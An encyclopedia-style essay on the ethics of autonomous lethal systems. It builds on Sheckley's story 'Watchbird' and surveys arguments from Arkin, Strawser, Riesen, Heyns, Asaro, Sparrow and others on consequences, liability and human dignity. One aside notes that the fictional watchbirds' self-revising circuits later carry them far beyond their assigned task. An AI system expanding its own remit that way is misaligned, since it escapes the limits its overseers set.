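# Should a machine that kills to prevent murder be deployed if it stops only some of them?

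## The dilemma and the terms it is argued in

An automated lethal system is a device that can kill without a person approving the particular use of force. Such a device might prevent many murders, though not all of them. Some people think the lives saved would be reason enough to deploy it, while others think human beings should make the decision to kill, however well the machine performs. Philosophers have argued the question mostly over weapons of war, but its best-known early statement is Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), an American science fiction short story about ordinary city streets.

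The story opens with seven manufacturers waiting to hear whether they may start delivering the watchbird, a small flying machine that detects a murderer about to strike and knocks him down with an electric shock. A government representative tells them that the President, with the consent of Congress, wants watchbirds for every city and town in the country. Only one manufacturer, Gelsen, objects. He sees a moral danger in letting a machine make decisions that are "rightfully Man's". Another company president answers that the watchbird will only reinforce what honest men have always decided. The government representative agrees that it is sad to leave a human problem to a machine, but he knows of no other way to stop murderers before they strike. He thinks restricting the watchbird on "philosophical grounds" would be unfair to the many innocent people murdered every year. Gelsen unhappily gives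 in.

His objection is narrower than it sounds. Gelsen declares himself wholly in favour of a machine that stops murder; what he cannot accept is its learning circuits. The basic watchbird works from fixed signs. Criminologists in the story have found that most people on the point of murder give off an unusual brain wave and unusual glandular secretions, and the machine searches for those. Some murderers show neither, so the designers added circuits with which the watchbirds work out new signs of murder and pass them to one another. The famous seventy per cent is an estimate for the version without these circuits. In other words, the machine that stops only some murders is the one Gelsen would have been content to build, and the quarrel at the meeting is over the remaining thirty per cent. (He was right to worry: the circuits later carry the watchbirds far beyond murder.)

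The watchbirds stun first, and their original instructions allow them to kill a murderer "if all other means failed". In an early scene, a hired gunman called Greco takes aim at a stranger, and a watchbird knocks him down. He gets up and aims again, and it knocks him down again. He tries once more from the ground, and the next shock kills him. Greco feels nothing about his work and gives off none of the usual signs, so if Gelsen's scruple had prevailed, the seventy per cent model would have missed him and his victim would have died.

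No person approved the shock that killed Greco, and no person would have approved the simpler model's shocks either. Gelsen objects to a machine that revises the standard for what counts as murder, but not to one that applies a fixed standard to the man in front of it, with lethal force if necessary. Many later critics would object to the fixed-standard machine too.

### The two arguments

Without the brain waves and the cigars, the case for deployment comes to this:

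1. Murderers will kill many innocent people unless something stops them.
2. An automated lethal system would stop a large share of these murders, more than any other available means.
3. The system would wrongly kill far fewer people than it saved.
4. A government that can prevent many wrongful deaths at the cost of far fewer, and has no better means of doing so, ought to do it.
5. So the government ought to deploy the system.

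And the case against:

1. Only a human being may decide to kill a particular person.
2. An automated lethal system kills particular people without a human being making that decision.
3. No number of prevented murders makes up for this wrong.
4. So nobody ought to deploy the system.

In each argument, the conclusion follows from the premises. But the conclusions conflict, so at least one premise is false, and the dispute is about which one.

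The seventy per cent figure supports only the claim that the machine would stop a large share of murders, but the argument for deployment doesn't need a more exact figure. The people the machine fails to save would have died without it too, so its incompleteness alone is not a reason to reject it. The claims that no other means would do as well and that wrongful killings would be few are easier to challenge. The government's man asserts that there is no other way but says nothing about wrongful killings.

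The argument against deployment depends on hardly any facts. The machine kills without a human decision by definition, so the argument rests on the moral claims that such killing is wrong and that no number of lives saved could make up for it. The second claim is much stronger, and an opponent of the machine need not hold it. He may instead think that there is a moral reason against machine killing, but that stronger reasons can outweigh it (a "pro tanto" reason). Or he may take a threshold view, on which a moral prohibition holds until obeying it would do enough harm. On either view, the conclusion no longer follows from principle alone, and he has to ask how many lives are at stake.

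### Approval, supervision and machines that act alone

Military writers sort armed machines by the operator's place in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine may find the target but fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, it fires without human approval or supervision.

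The American military's definitions follow this scheme. They classify weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, but a June 2026 draft for the expert group that meets in Geneva, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), refers to components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without such intervention. This report uses what these definitions share and calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it can kill people, it is also an automated lethal system. A machine that waits for approval before every shot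 is neither an autonomous weapon nor an automated lethal system.

The line between supervised and unsupervised machines is harder to draw. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander switches on and that then fires at anything moving in a given area. The commander can switch it off again, but presumably he supervises it only if he can follow what the gun is doing and react in time. Very fast systems, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, leave a person little ability to do either. The watchbirds are an easier case, because nobody monitors them and the engineers can turn one off only when it comes in for its weekly repair check.

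### Errors and objections

If a city sees a hundred murder attempts in a year and the machine stops seventy, its catch rate, the share of real murder attempts it stops, is seventy per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations in which the system wrongly uses force. A good figure for one does not guarantee a good figure for the other. A machine that shocked everyone it met, for example, would have a high catch rate but also a very high false alarm rate. At the manufacturers' meeting nobody asks about false alarms. Estimating the number of wrongful shocks also requires the base rate, which is how common real murder attempts are among all the situations the system examines. Because the base rate is very low, even a small false alarm rate could mean a great many innocent victims.

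Complaints about such errors are contingent objections, which depend on how the machine performs or how people use it and could lapse if that changed. A principled objection would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people. The two are easy to confuse. Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953* (2013) offered the exchange between Gelsen and the government's man as a comment on drones. A reader protested that the real problem was more prosaic, since probably nobody could ensure that an autonomous armed machine always did what it was supposed to do. Better engineering, if it were possible, would answer this contingent objection, but no engineering would answer Gelsen's worry about decisions that are rightfully Man's.

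A principled objection to machine killing need not be absolute, since someone can believe that there is always a reason against it but that a weightier reason sometimes overrides it. The greater difficulty is stating the objection. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find it grotesque for an autonomous weapon to kill a human being, yet critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier. *Robots and respect* develops one possible explanation, that machine killing fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

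### Consequences, rights and liability

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Most of them think it makes no difference in itself whether a person, a machine or a falling tree causes a death. They care about how many people die and what else follows, including fear, abuse and error. A consequentialist can therefore oppose the watchbird, but the objections will depend on what effects it has.

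On a rights-based view, each person has claims against others, above all the claim not to be killed. These claims limit what others may do to him, even to bring about a better overall outcome. Such a view can still permit some killing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways of justifying a killing to someone who takes rights seriously.

One way to justify a killing is to show that it is the lesser evil. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If she may turn it, that is because five deaths are much worse than one. The workman still has a right not to be killed, so a slight net gain would not be enough to justify killing him, and many people think that someone owes compensation for his death.

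The other justification is liability. A person is liable if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed in defence of others. For example, a jealous man sets out to murder a rival, who can save himself only by throwing a grenade. The grenade would kill one person and save one, so throwing it would not reduce the number of deaths. Almost everyone except strict pacifists still thinks that the rival may throw it and that the attacker has no grounds for complaint.

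An automated lethal system would probably kill both murderers, who are liable to be killed, and passers-by, who are not. Rights-based ethics is more lenient about killing the murderers than a count of lives would be. For example, if a gang attacks one innocent person, it seems proportionate to kill many of the gang to save him. But rights-based ethics is much stricter about killing the passers-by. So it is a mistake to assume that consequentialists will support the machine and believers in rights will oppose it.

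Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) sorts the theories into three camps, which appeal to the aggressor's fault, to his forfeiting a right against attack, and to his responsibility for an unjust threat. Greco, a professional who knows what he is doing, is liable on any of them. A man who attacks because of a delusion is not at fault and perhaps not responsible, and some philosophers conclude that he keeps his right against attack even though he will kill an innocent person unless he is stopped. Other people only look dangerous. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, the innocent twin of an escaped murderer rings a doorbell to ask to use the telephone, and the householder, who has seen the news, reaches for her shotgun. Her mistake is reasonable, but the twin still has a right not to be shot. A machine that relies on brain waves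 or gestures is in the householder's position, because its evidence that a person is liable can be misleading.

Even a liable attacker keeps some protection. Force against him must be proportionate, so nobody may kill to prevent a slap. It must also be necessary, which rules out killing where a milder method would work. Necessity depends on each method's chance of success as well as the harm it does. If killing an attacker has a ninety per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has only a ten per cent chance, killing him is probably necessary. If breaking his arm has a seventy per cent chance, perhaps it is not.

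### War, policing and prevention

The same machine can be easier or harder to defend depending on where it operates, because what justifies killing differs from place to place.

In war, soldiers may lawfully attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, even those who are asleep or otherwise threatening no one at that moment. This permission ends once a fighter surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Attackers must also distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Since a lawful target has no legal right to be left alone, a critic of an autonomous weapon that strikes one has to explain what is wrong with a machine doing what a soldier may lawfully do.

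Police officers have no enemy fighters to identify. They may kill only as a last resort, to stop a threat to life that nothing milder will stop, and otherwise the suspect goes before a court. A police machine therefore has to do more than recognise a type of person. Somebody or something has to judge, in each case, whether a warning or a shock would be enough. The watchbird follows a crude version of this rule by stunning before it kills.

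Prevention is the strangest of the three settings because the target has not yet acted. One of Sheckley's policemen points out that a court cannot hang a man for murder until he commits one. The captain explains that the idea is to stop him beforehand, but admits he does not know whether anyone will then arrest the man. Since there is no murder yet to punish, the watchbird's shock has to be justified as a private citizen's use of force would be, as defence of a person under threat. The criminal law ordinarily allows that only when the threat is imminent.

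Greco meets that condition because his pistol is raised, but a man who has only bought a pistol and made a plan does not. Critics of the imminence rule would replace it with a test of necessity, which would let a victim act sooner if he could not save himself by waiting until the last moment. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* follows this dispute from battered women to the invasion of Iraq. A machine that could detect murder well in advance would sharpen the dispute, because the earlier it struck, the less its target would have done to lose his rights and the more time there would have been to try something other than killing him.

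## The case for deployment: the lives it would save

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the most detailed case for letting machines decide when to kill, and he begins with how badly people do it. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent of them said they had unnecessarily damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a noncombatant. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The angriest were about twice as likely as the calmest to mistreat people. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite training in ethics.

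Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war in battle, however well trained they are. A machine might do better. It has no life to protect, so when it isn't sure who someone is, it can hold its fire even if that means being destroyed. Engineers can leave out fear and anger, and can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit, under stress, of fitting new information to what one already believes. That habit probably contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors than people, to combine more information before firing, and perhaps to report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

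The survey is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare a machine against. It shows only that many soldiers had ugly attitudes and that some of them hit people. Some of the advantages also don't require taking the decision away from a person. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone doesn't need to shoot first either, because he may be far from the fighting. He can still be angry or tired, or see what he expects to see, and Arkin cites reports that blamed drone crews for the deaths of Afghan civilians. So the argument for autonomy over remote control rests mainly on machines having better judgement and speed, which engineers have yet to demonstrate.

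Arkin's own conclusions are cautious. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he suggests there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they could keep the laws of war better than soldiers. But he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In his counterpoint in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, he would confine such weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. He would use them in intense wars between states but not against insurgents, because insurgents fight where civilians live. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he says governments should ban the technology if it cannot reduce harm to civilians. The watchbird would fail several of these tests because it works alone and patrols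 city streets, where almost everyone is a civilian.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues also designed a component to keep an armed robot within the law. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control system, which proposes attacks, and its weapons. It cannot start an attack, only pass, alter or block one. It checks each proposal in four steps:

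1. The robot's sensors classify the target, for example as a combatant, and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, although it may move to get a better look.
2. The governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
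3. The governor then looks for an obligation. Unless the orders require an attack on a target of this kind, the robot holds its fire.
4. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. The more important the target, the more harm to bystanders it will accept.

The engineers tried this out on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a position from which a bomb will spare both buildings, and it allows the attack even though the bomb may kill whoever is in the taxi. (The engineers invented the weapon data and the levels of acceptable harm for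 the demonstration.)

The people in the taxi are not liable to be killed, so killing them could be justified only as the lesser evil. The laws of war allow some killings of this kind. Police have no comparable permission to bomb a taxi because a gunman is parked beside it, so a governor for a police machine would need a much stricter fourth step.

A more serious difficulty is that the whole design depends on its first step, in which sensors must tell combatants from civilians and measure the certainty of each identification. If they wrongly give a high certainty that a farmer carrying a shovel is a gunman, the machine may pass every remaining check and kill him. Arkin lists this among the unsolved problems and calls his laboratory's work "baby-steps". The governor shows how a machine could apply rules to a correct description of the scene, but not that a machine can produce such a description.

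### Unnecessary risk

Arkin is mainly concerned with civilians in the line of fire, while the philosopher Bradley Strawser starts with the people whom governments send to do dangerous work. His principle of unnecessary risk, published in 2010, is roughly that anyone who orders another person to do something good should not expose that person to a risk of death if safer means would do the job as well, provided those means are not unjust and do not make the world worse. If a bomb squad has a robot that can defuse a bomb as well as an officer can, a commander who sends the officer anyway wrongs him, even if he comes back unhurt.

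Strawser used the principle to defend remotely piloted drones. He argued that the military has a duty to use drones instead of crewed aircraft when the military action is just and drones can carry it out without a significant loss of capability. He thought the principled objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override this duty.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen thinks that Strawser's argument should be taken further. A drone pilot in a Nevada bunker is already about as safe as he can be, so an autonomous drone would hardly reduce his risk of death. But he may still suffer psychologically, and drone operators have mental health problems at levels comparable to those of conventional combat pilots. He also risks becoming culpable for a wrongful killing, which Riesen calls a moral risk. Riesen thinks states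 should protect soldiers from unnecessary physical, psychological and moral risks. He concludes that states would be obliged to deploy an autonomous weapon once it kept the laws of war as reliably as the average system under human control. This is an easier test than Arkin's, since the machine only has to match people. The obligation can be overridden, but Riesen considers it a strong reason against a ban.

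Riesen supports the idea of moral risk with an example in which the United States is considering a strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either a single commander can decide or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers can vote, and the two are equally likely to be right. Riesen prefers the panel because no one person would carry all the guilt for a mistake. He compares guilt with pain, which he thinks is better spread over a hundred people feeling one unit each than borne by one person feeling a hundred. An autonomous weapon, he argues, would similarly spread the blame for a mistake among designers, testers and regulators.

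The panel is a poor comparison. Its eleven members consider these three civilians and decide whether to kill them. The designers of an autonomous weapon decide in advance how it should treat people of various descriptions, but nobody decides whether to kill the particular people in the house. Opponents object to the absence of that decision, so an example in which people do decide cannot show that the objection is mistaken. Spreading the guilt also benefits the people who do the killing, and it is not obvious how much weight this benefit should have against the interests of those they kill by mistake.

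Riesen's other argument is more useful to the machine's defenders. Soldiers often shoot to kill because trying anything milder would put their own lives at risk. A robot can be put at risk instead, so its owners could have it use non-lethal force more often and require greater certainty about the target before it uses any force. Riesen admits that this argument also applies to remotely controlled machines, and it supports a robot that stuns more than one that kills.

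The retired US Marine officer T. X. Hammes makes a blunter case in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023). In Ukraine, both armies were flying hundreds of drones at a time and jamming each other's radio links. Hammes expected future wars to involve thousands of drones, too many for people to steer one by one, and thought it would be unethical for a democracy to send its citizens into such a war without the weapons to win it. He makes an exception for earlier American campaigns, in which operators followed one suspect for days or weeks and commanders took legal advice before striking. He says it was right to refuse autonomous weapons under those conditions, and still is. His argument depends on having no time for a human decision, so it would apply to a murder that is seconds away but not to one that a machine has detected a week ahead.

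Critics reply that weapons that protect soldiers may make war too easy to start. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remotely controlled weapons appeal to democratic leaders because voters do not want to die, or lose their children, for aims they may not think worth it. If safer soldiers mean more wars, a principle of protecting soldiers could lead to more deaths overall. Riesen answers that the same complaint applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. That seems fair, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

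For the original dilemma, Strawser's principle has a simpler limitation, which is that it applies only to people whom someone has ordered into danger. A watchbird might protect a few police officers, but nearly everyone it saves would be an ordinary resident under nobody's orders.

### Imperfect machines and driverless cars

Neither Arkin nor Riesen asks for a perfect machine. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin's main point is that an autonomous weapon need only do better than the average soldier. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against such weapons, concedes in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that the law cannot reasonably demand perfection of machines when humans are incapable of it. Simpson and Müller (2015) hold in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that the crucial question is whether the machines distribute risk fairly,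 which they could do while still making mistakes.

Rejecting a machine because it makes mistakes means choosing whatever happens without it, and people will make mistakes then too. An objector therefore has to show that the machine would make more mistakes, or ones that are worse in some way.

The right comparison depends on what the machine replaces. An autonomous weapon that replaces a soldier may wrongly kill ten civilians where the soldier would have killed twenty. The watchbird mostly doesn't replace anyone. If it fatally shocks an innocent man on an empty street, his death is an additional one, because no police officer would have been there to kill him by mistake. Its defenders have to justify that death by the murders the watchbird prevents, and showing that it is more accurate than a policeman isn't enough.

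Driverless cars present a real choice between an imperfect machine now and a better one later. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied that choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They used a computer model to compare future road deaths in the United States under three policies. One allowed driverless cars onto the market once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The others waited until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Kalra and Groves ran the model under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve.

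In the short term, the permissive policy saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term it saved more under all of them, in many cases over half a million more. This was partly because a car that is slightly safer than a human driver begins saving lives as soon as it replaces one. In the model, the cars could also improve with experience on the road, so deploying them earlier could make them safer sooner.

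There was little evidence about how safe driverless cars would be when Kalra and Groves published these figures, but there is more now. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that the American company Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo produced the study itself, and it provides little evidence about deaths alone. American drivers cause only a little over one death per hundred million miles, so even human drivers would probably not have killed anyone over that distance. Still, on serious injuries the cars come closer to RAND's strict standards than to its lenient one.

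So waiting for a nearly perfect machine can be a deadly mistake. But the comparison with an automated lethal system has an important limit, because nobody builds a car to harm anyone. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, something has gone wrong with a machine meant to carry people, but when a watchbird kills an innocent man, it has done to him exactly what its makers designed it to do to murderers. The government authorised deliberate lethal force against anyone the machine identified, knowing that some identifications would be false.

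A consequentialist may reply that the innocent man and the pedestrian both end up dead. That is true, so the comparison helps against someone who rejects the watchbird only because it is unreliable. But most people who believe in rights think that aiming force at someone needs a stronger justification than exposing him to a small risk of accident. On their view, a margin of 10 per cent might justify deploying a car but fall far short of justifying a weapon.

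RAND's point about learning also applies poorly to a machine that kills. A car can learn from a near miss or a dented bumper, but a lethal machine that learned while in use would learn partly from killing innocent people. Each lesson might change its standard for identifying murderers, which is what Gelsen feared from the watchbird's learning circuits.

### Murders that a government fails to prevent

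The pedestrian and the innocent man both die because of something a machine did, while the murder victim whom no machine saves dies because the government did not act. Many people think a government is less to blame for deaths of the second kind. If this view is right, the case for deployment is weaker than a count of lives suggests. The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule attacked the view in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005).

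Sunstein and Vermeule started from econometric studies that seemed to show that executions deter murder. One estimate was that each execution prevented about eighteen murders. Sunstein and Vermeule did not vouch for the figure, but asked what would follow if it were roughly true. A state that refused to execute murderers would then be letting many innocent people die to spare a smaller number of guilty ones. They concluded that capital punishment might be obligatory, not merely permissible.

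Sunstein and Vermeule doubt that governments can use the distinction between killing someone by execution and letting someone die by failing to deter a murder, whatever its merits for private individuals. A bystander who fails to rescue a stranger may have had nothing to do with the danger, but a government always has some policy on murder. It decides how many police officers to hire, which punishments to impose and which risks to tolerate. If it knowingly chooses measures that will leave more people dead, it cannot say that it merely stood aside. They suspect that people overlook this because the condemned man is identifiable and the people his execution would save are not.

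They also considered the objection that courts sometimes convict the innocent and that executions fall unequally on different groups. They replied that murder kills innocent people far more often, and that it falls on people just as arbitrarily and unequally.

The argument fits the watchbird well. It supports the claim that a government ought to prevent many wrongful deaths when doing so causes far fewer. The case for the watchbird is even stronger in one respect than the case for execution, because Greco was liable to defensive force, whereas a condemned prisoner is in a cell and threatens nobody. The state kills the prisoner to influence other people.

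Carol Steiker, also a law professor, replied to Sunstein and Vermeule in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). She agrees that governments have special duties to protect people, but argues that this doesn't make a murder the government failed to deter morally equivalent to an execution. The government kills the prisoner on purpose, but does not intend the murder victim's death, even if it could have done more to prevent it. Execution may also be a distinct kind of injustice, an undeserved punishment. Steiker adds that if preventing enough murders makes an execution obligatory, it could also make other brutal or disproportionate punishments obligatory, provided that they deterred enough people.

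Steiker is right that the two sides skip a step if they conclude that a government's omissions are as bad as its killings just because it is responsible for both. A health ministry that funds too few ambulances is responsible for the resulting deaths, but it has not done the same thing as a ministry that kills patients for their organs, even if the organs would save more people than the ambulances. Sunstein and Vermeule show that a government must justify not deploying the watchbird, but not that it may treat the people the machine would wrongly kill as interchangeable with those it would save.

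How much of Steiker's reply applies to the watchbird depends on whom it kills. Her complaint about unjust punishment does not apply, since the machine defends people and punishes nobody. Her point about purposeful killing has little force in Greco's case, because killing on purpose can be justified in defence of an innocent person. It has much more force when the target was harmless, because the government's machine then purposely killed a man who did not deserve to die.

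The factual half of the argument has fared worse than the moral half. In 2012 *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, reviewed more than three decades of studies. It concluded that the studies were not informative about whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect, and that nobody should use them to decide policy. The studies generally left out the other punishments for murder, such as life imprisonment, although the relevant question is whether execution deters more murders than those do. They also relied on doubtful assumptions about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. Sunstein had already changed his reading of the evidence by 2008, when he and the economist Justin Wolfers wrote in a newspaper article that the data did not establish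 a deterrent effect.

Later work has not supported the figure of eighteen. Charles Manski and John Pepper (2013) showed that the same American data could imply that the death penalty deterred murder or that it increased it, depending on the researcher's assumptions. Stephen Oliphant (2022) compared states that had suspended executions with weighted combinations of similar states that had not, and found no evidence that the suspensions had led to more homicides. This design is better than most earlier ones, but it cannot rule out a deterrent effect, because states that suspend executions were usually carrying out few beforehand.

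None of this refutes Sunstein and Vermeule's conditional claim. The watchbird also does not rely on deterrence alone, because it can stop a killer in the act, and witnesses can sometimes see that it has. But if it strikes before an attack begins, witnesses have no attack to see, and someone has to estimate whether the person it killed would have committed murder.

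## The objection from human dignity

Many critics think the machine wrongs the man it kills even if he was about to commit murder, nothing milder would have stopped him, and no bystander was harmed. In their view, killing someone through a process that cannot recognise him as a person violates his dignity, even if a human being could permissibly have killed him.

Dignity here means the standing of a person as opposed to a thing. Nobody has to earn it, and a murderer keeps it even when he loses his right not to be attacked. The objection is therefore one of principle, which some campaigners count as an advantage. The usual complaint against autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that engineers might one day solve this problem. The complaint also seems to imply that machines may kill soldiers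 as long as civilians stay safe. Rosert and Sauer prefer to say that only humans should ever make decisions to kill.

### A life reduced to data

Christof Heyns was a South African professor of human rights law and the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In 2013 he called on states to suspend the development and use of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asks separately whether machines can choose targets as well as people do and whether they should do so even if they can. He accepts that machines may come to choose targets better than people and that a ban could then lead to more deaths, but he would still ban autonomous weapons that nobody meaningfully controls.

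One of Heyns's reasons is that a machine reduces its target to the zeros and ones of digital code. It checks whether a man fits a description, and would treat anyone else who fit it the same way. He thinks each person is entitled to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual.

Another objection is that the target has nobody to appeal to. Heyns admits that people under fire rarely get the chance to plead with the enemy, but while the enemy is human, some hope of mercy remains. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety, whereas a machine set to use all the force the law allowed would have fired.

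Stigler could show mercy because the bomber's crew were lawful targets whom he had no immediate need to kill. But if a policeman takes pity on Greco as Greco aims his pistol, the victim dies. A machine's lack of mercy could therefore lead to many deaths in war but far fewer in the defence of others, where the rule of necessity already forbids killing anyone who could safely be spared. An innocent suspect would benefit more from having someone to appeal to, since he can explain himself, but that is a contingent objection about mistakes.

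Heyns also objects that whoever programs the machine decides in advance, and in the abstract, to kill people. He compares this with a mandatory death penalty, which stops a judge from considering the individual defendant, and with a German law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down that law in 2006, partly because shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of those on board.

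The German ruling helps him less than it may seem. The court was concerned with the dignity of the passengers and crew. It found no such violation in shooting at the hijackers, because a state that makes attackers bear the consequences of their own choices treats them as responsible persons. On that reasoning, dignity protects the passers-by whom a watchbird might kill, but not obviously Greco.

### Killing without a judgement

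The philosopher Peter Asaro offered a more legal version of the objection in 2012. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, which labels his view "Prohibitionism", quotes his claim that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". As Heyns sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person has the authority to use lethal force only if he has applied his mind to whether it is justified.
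2. Nobody can delegate an authority he does not have, so nobody can authorise killing without such a judgement.
3. A machine cannot make the judgement.
4. So nobody can authorise a machine to kill, and the deaths it causes are arbitrary, which means that they violate the right to life.

The argument does not require the target to suffer anything extra. If a court clerk passes the same sentence the judge would have passed, the prisoner serves the same number of years but can still complain that the clerk had no right to sentence him. Heyns makes a similar comparison with computer judges, which he thinks people would reject even if lawyers could not tell their rulings from human ones.

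Defenders of the weapons reply that nobody delegates the decision to kill. Renic and Schwarz (*Crimes of Dispassion*, 2023) report this reply from Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller, who hold that the machine carries out rules that people gave it, so the people who deploy it have decided to kill. At a Red Cross conference, Conroy likewise described such weapons as extensions of human will (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024).

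Somebody made a judgement, but it may have been about a kind of person, not about the man who died. Asaro's argument depends on whether such a judgement is enough. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. If the law and morality of killing require a judgement about every individual, they forbid most artillery fire as well. If a judgement about the attack as a whole is enough, a commander who releases a machine for ten minutes over a battlefield without civilians has arguably made one.

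Heyns is more lenient, requiring human deliberation somewhere in the process but not before every shot. In one of his examples, an enemy commander is in a building with several civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a weapon that could enter and attack only the commander would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks this could be acceptable, because a person has chosen the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release. Even so, he might forbid such a weapon if armies were likely to misuse it elsewhere.

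Heyns thinks dignity rules out certain uses of the machine but not the machine itself. His test is whether people keep meaningful human control, which roughly means that someone understands the system, can intervene in time and can answer for the result. The watchbird fails even a generous version of this test, because it patrols a whole city for a week at a time and no person has chosen Greco or anyone else as a target.

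### Respect, contempt and convention

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow is more concerned with what machine killing expresses. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he builds on Thomas Nagel's idea that even violence in war must remain a relationship between persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy can still acknowledge him as a human being. Sparrow thinks that sending a machine to do it breaks this relationship and treats the enemy like vermin. Such an insult need not do any further harm, just as a soldier who mutilates a corpse shows contempt for the dead man without taking anything more from him.

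Which acts show contempt depends partly on convention, as Sparrow accepts, so it matters that so many people find the weapons repugnant. Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined an interfaith call for action against "killer robots" in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in a 2018 report on ethics that it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are, and that leaving the decision to a machine undermines the dignity of the people killed. According to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026), the organisation's president and the UN Secretary-General warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of machines targeting human beings by themselves.

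The Catholic Church has given the fullest reasons for this objection. Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in an encyclical in May 2026, and in November the Holy See, which represents the Church in diplomacy, submitted a position paper to a weapons conference in Geneva. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* quotes the paper's central claim, that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves conscience and recognising others as people. An archbishop speaking for the Holy See had earlier said, according to CBCEW's *Holy See*, that a machine can choose among options, but that deciding involves weighing values and duties.

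The Geneva paper also separates dignity from legality. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, it holds that obeying the laws of war is not enough, because those laws do not settle whether anyone may delegate killing. The Holy See also requires more than a person who watches, and it does not count his supervision as control if events move too fast for him to question the machine.

This agreement helps Sparrow, because an act may express contempt simply because most people regard it as contemptuous. But conventions change, and if people came to think of a police machine as they now think of a burglar alarm, Sparrow's objection would lose much of its force. Asaro's objection rests on a belief about who has the authority to kill, and such a belief does not become true because many people share it.

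### Is a bomb more respectful?

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in the same journal later in 2016. They argued that he had found no real difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that most people accept. A crew that launches a cruise missile may know nothing about the people the missile will kill. If the launch can still be respectful because of the crew's attitude, so can the use of an autonomous weapon. They also thought that respect for people could favour sending machines instead of soldiers if doing so would kill fewer civilians.

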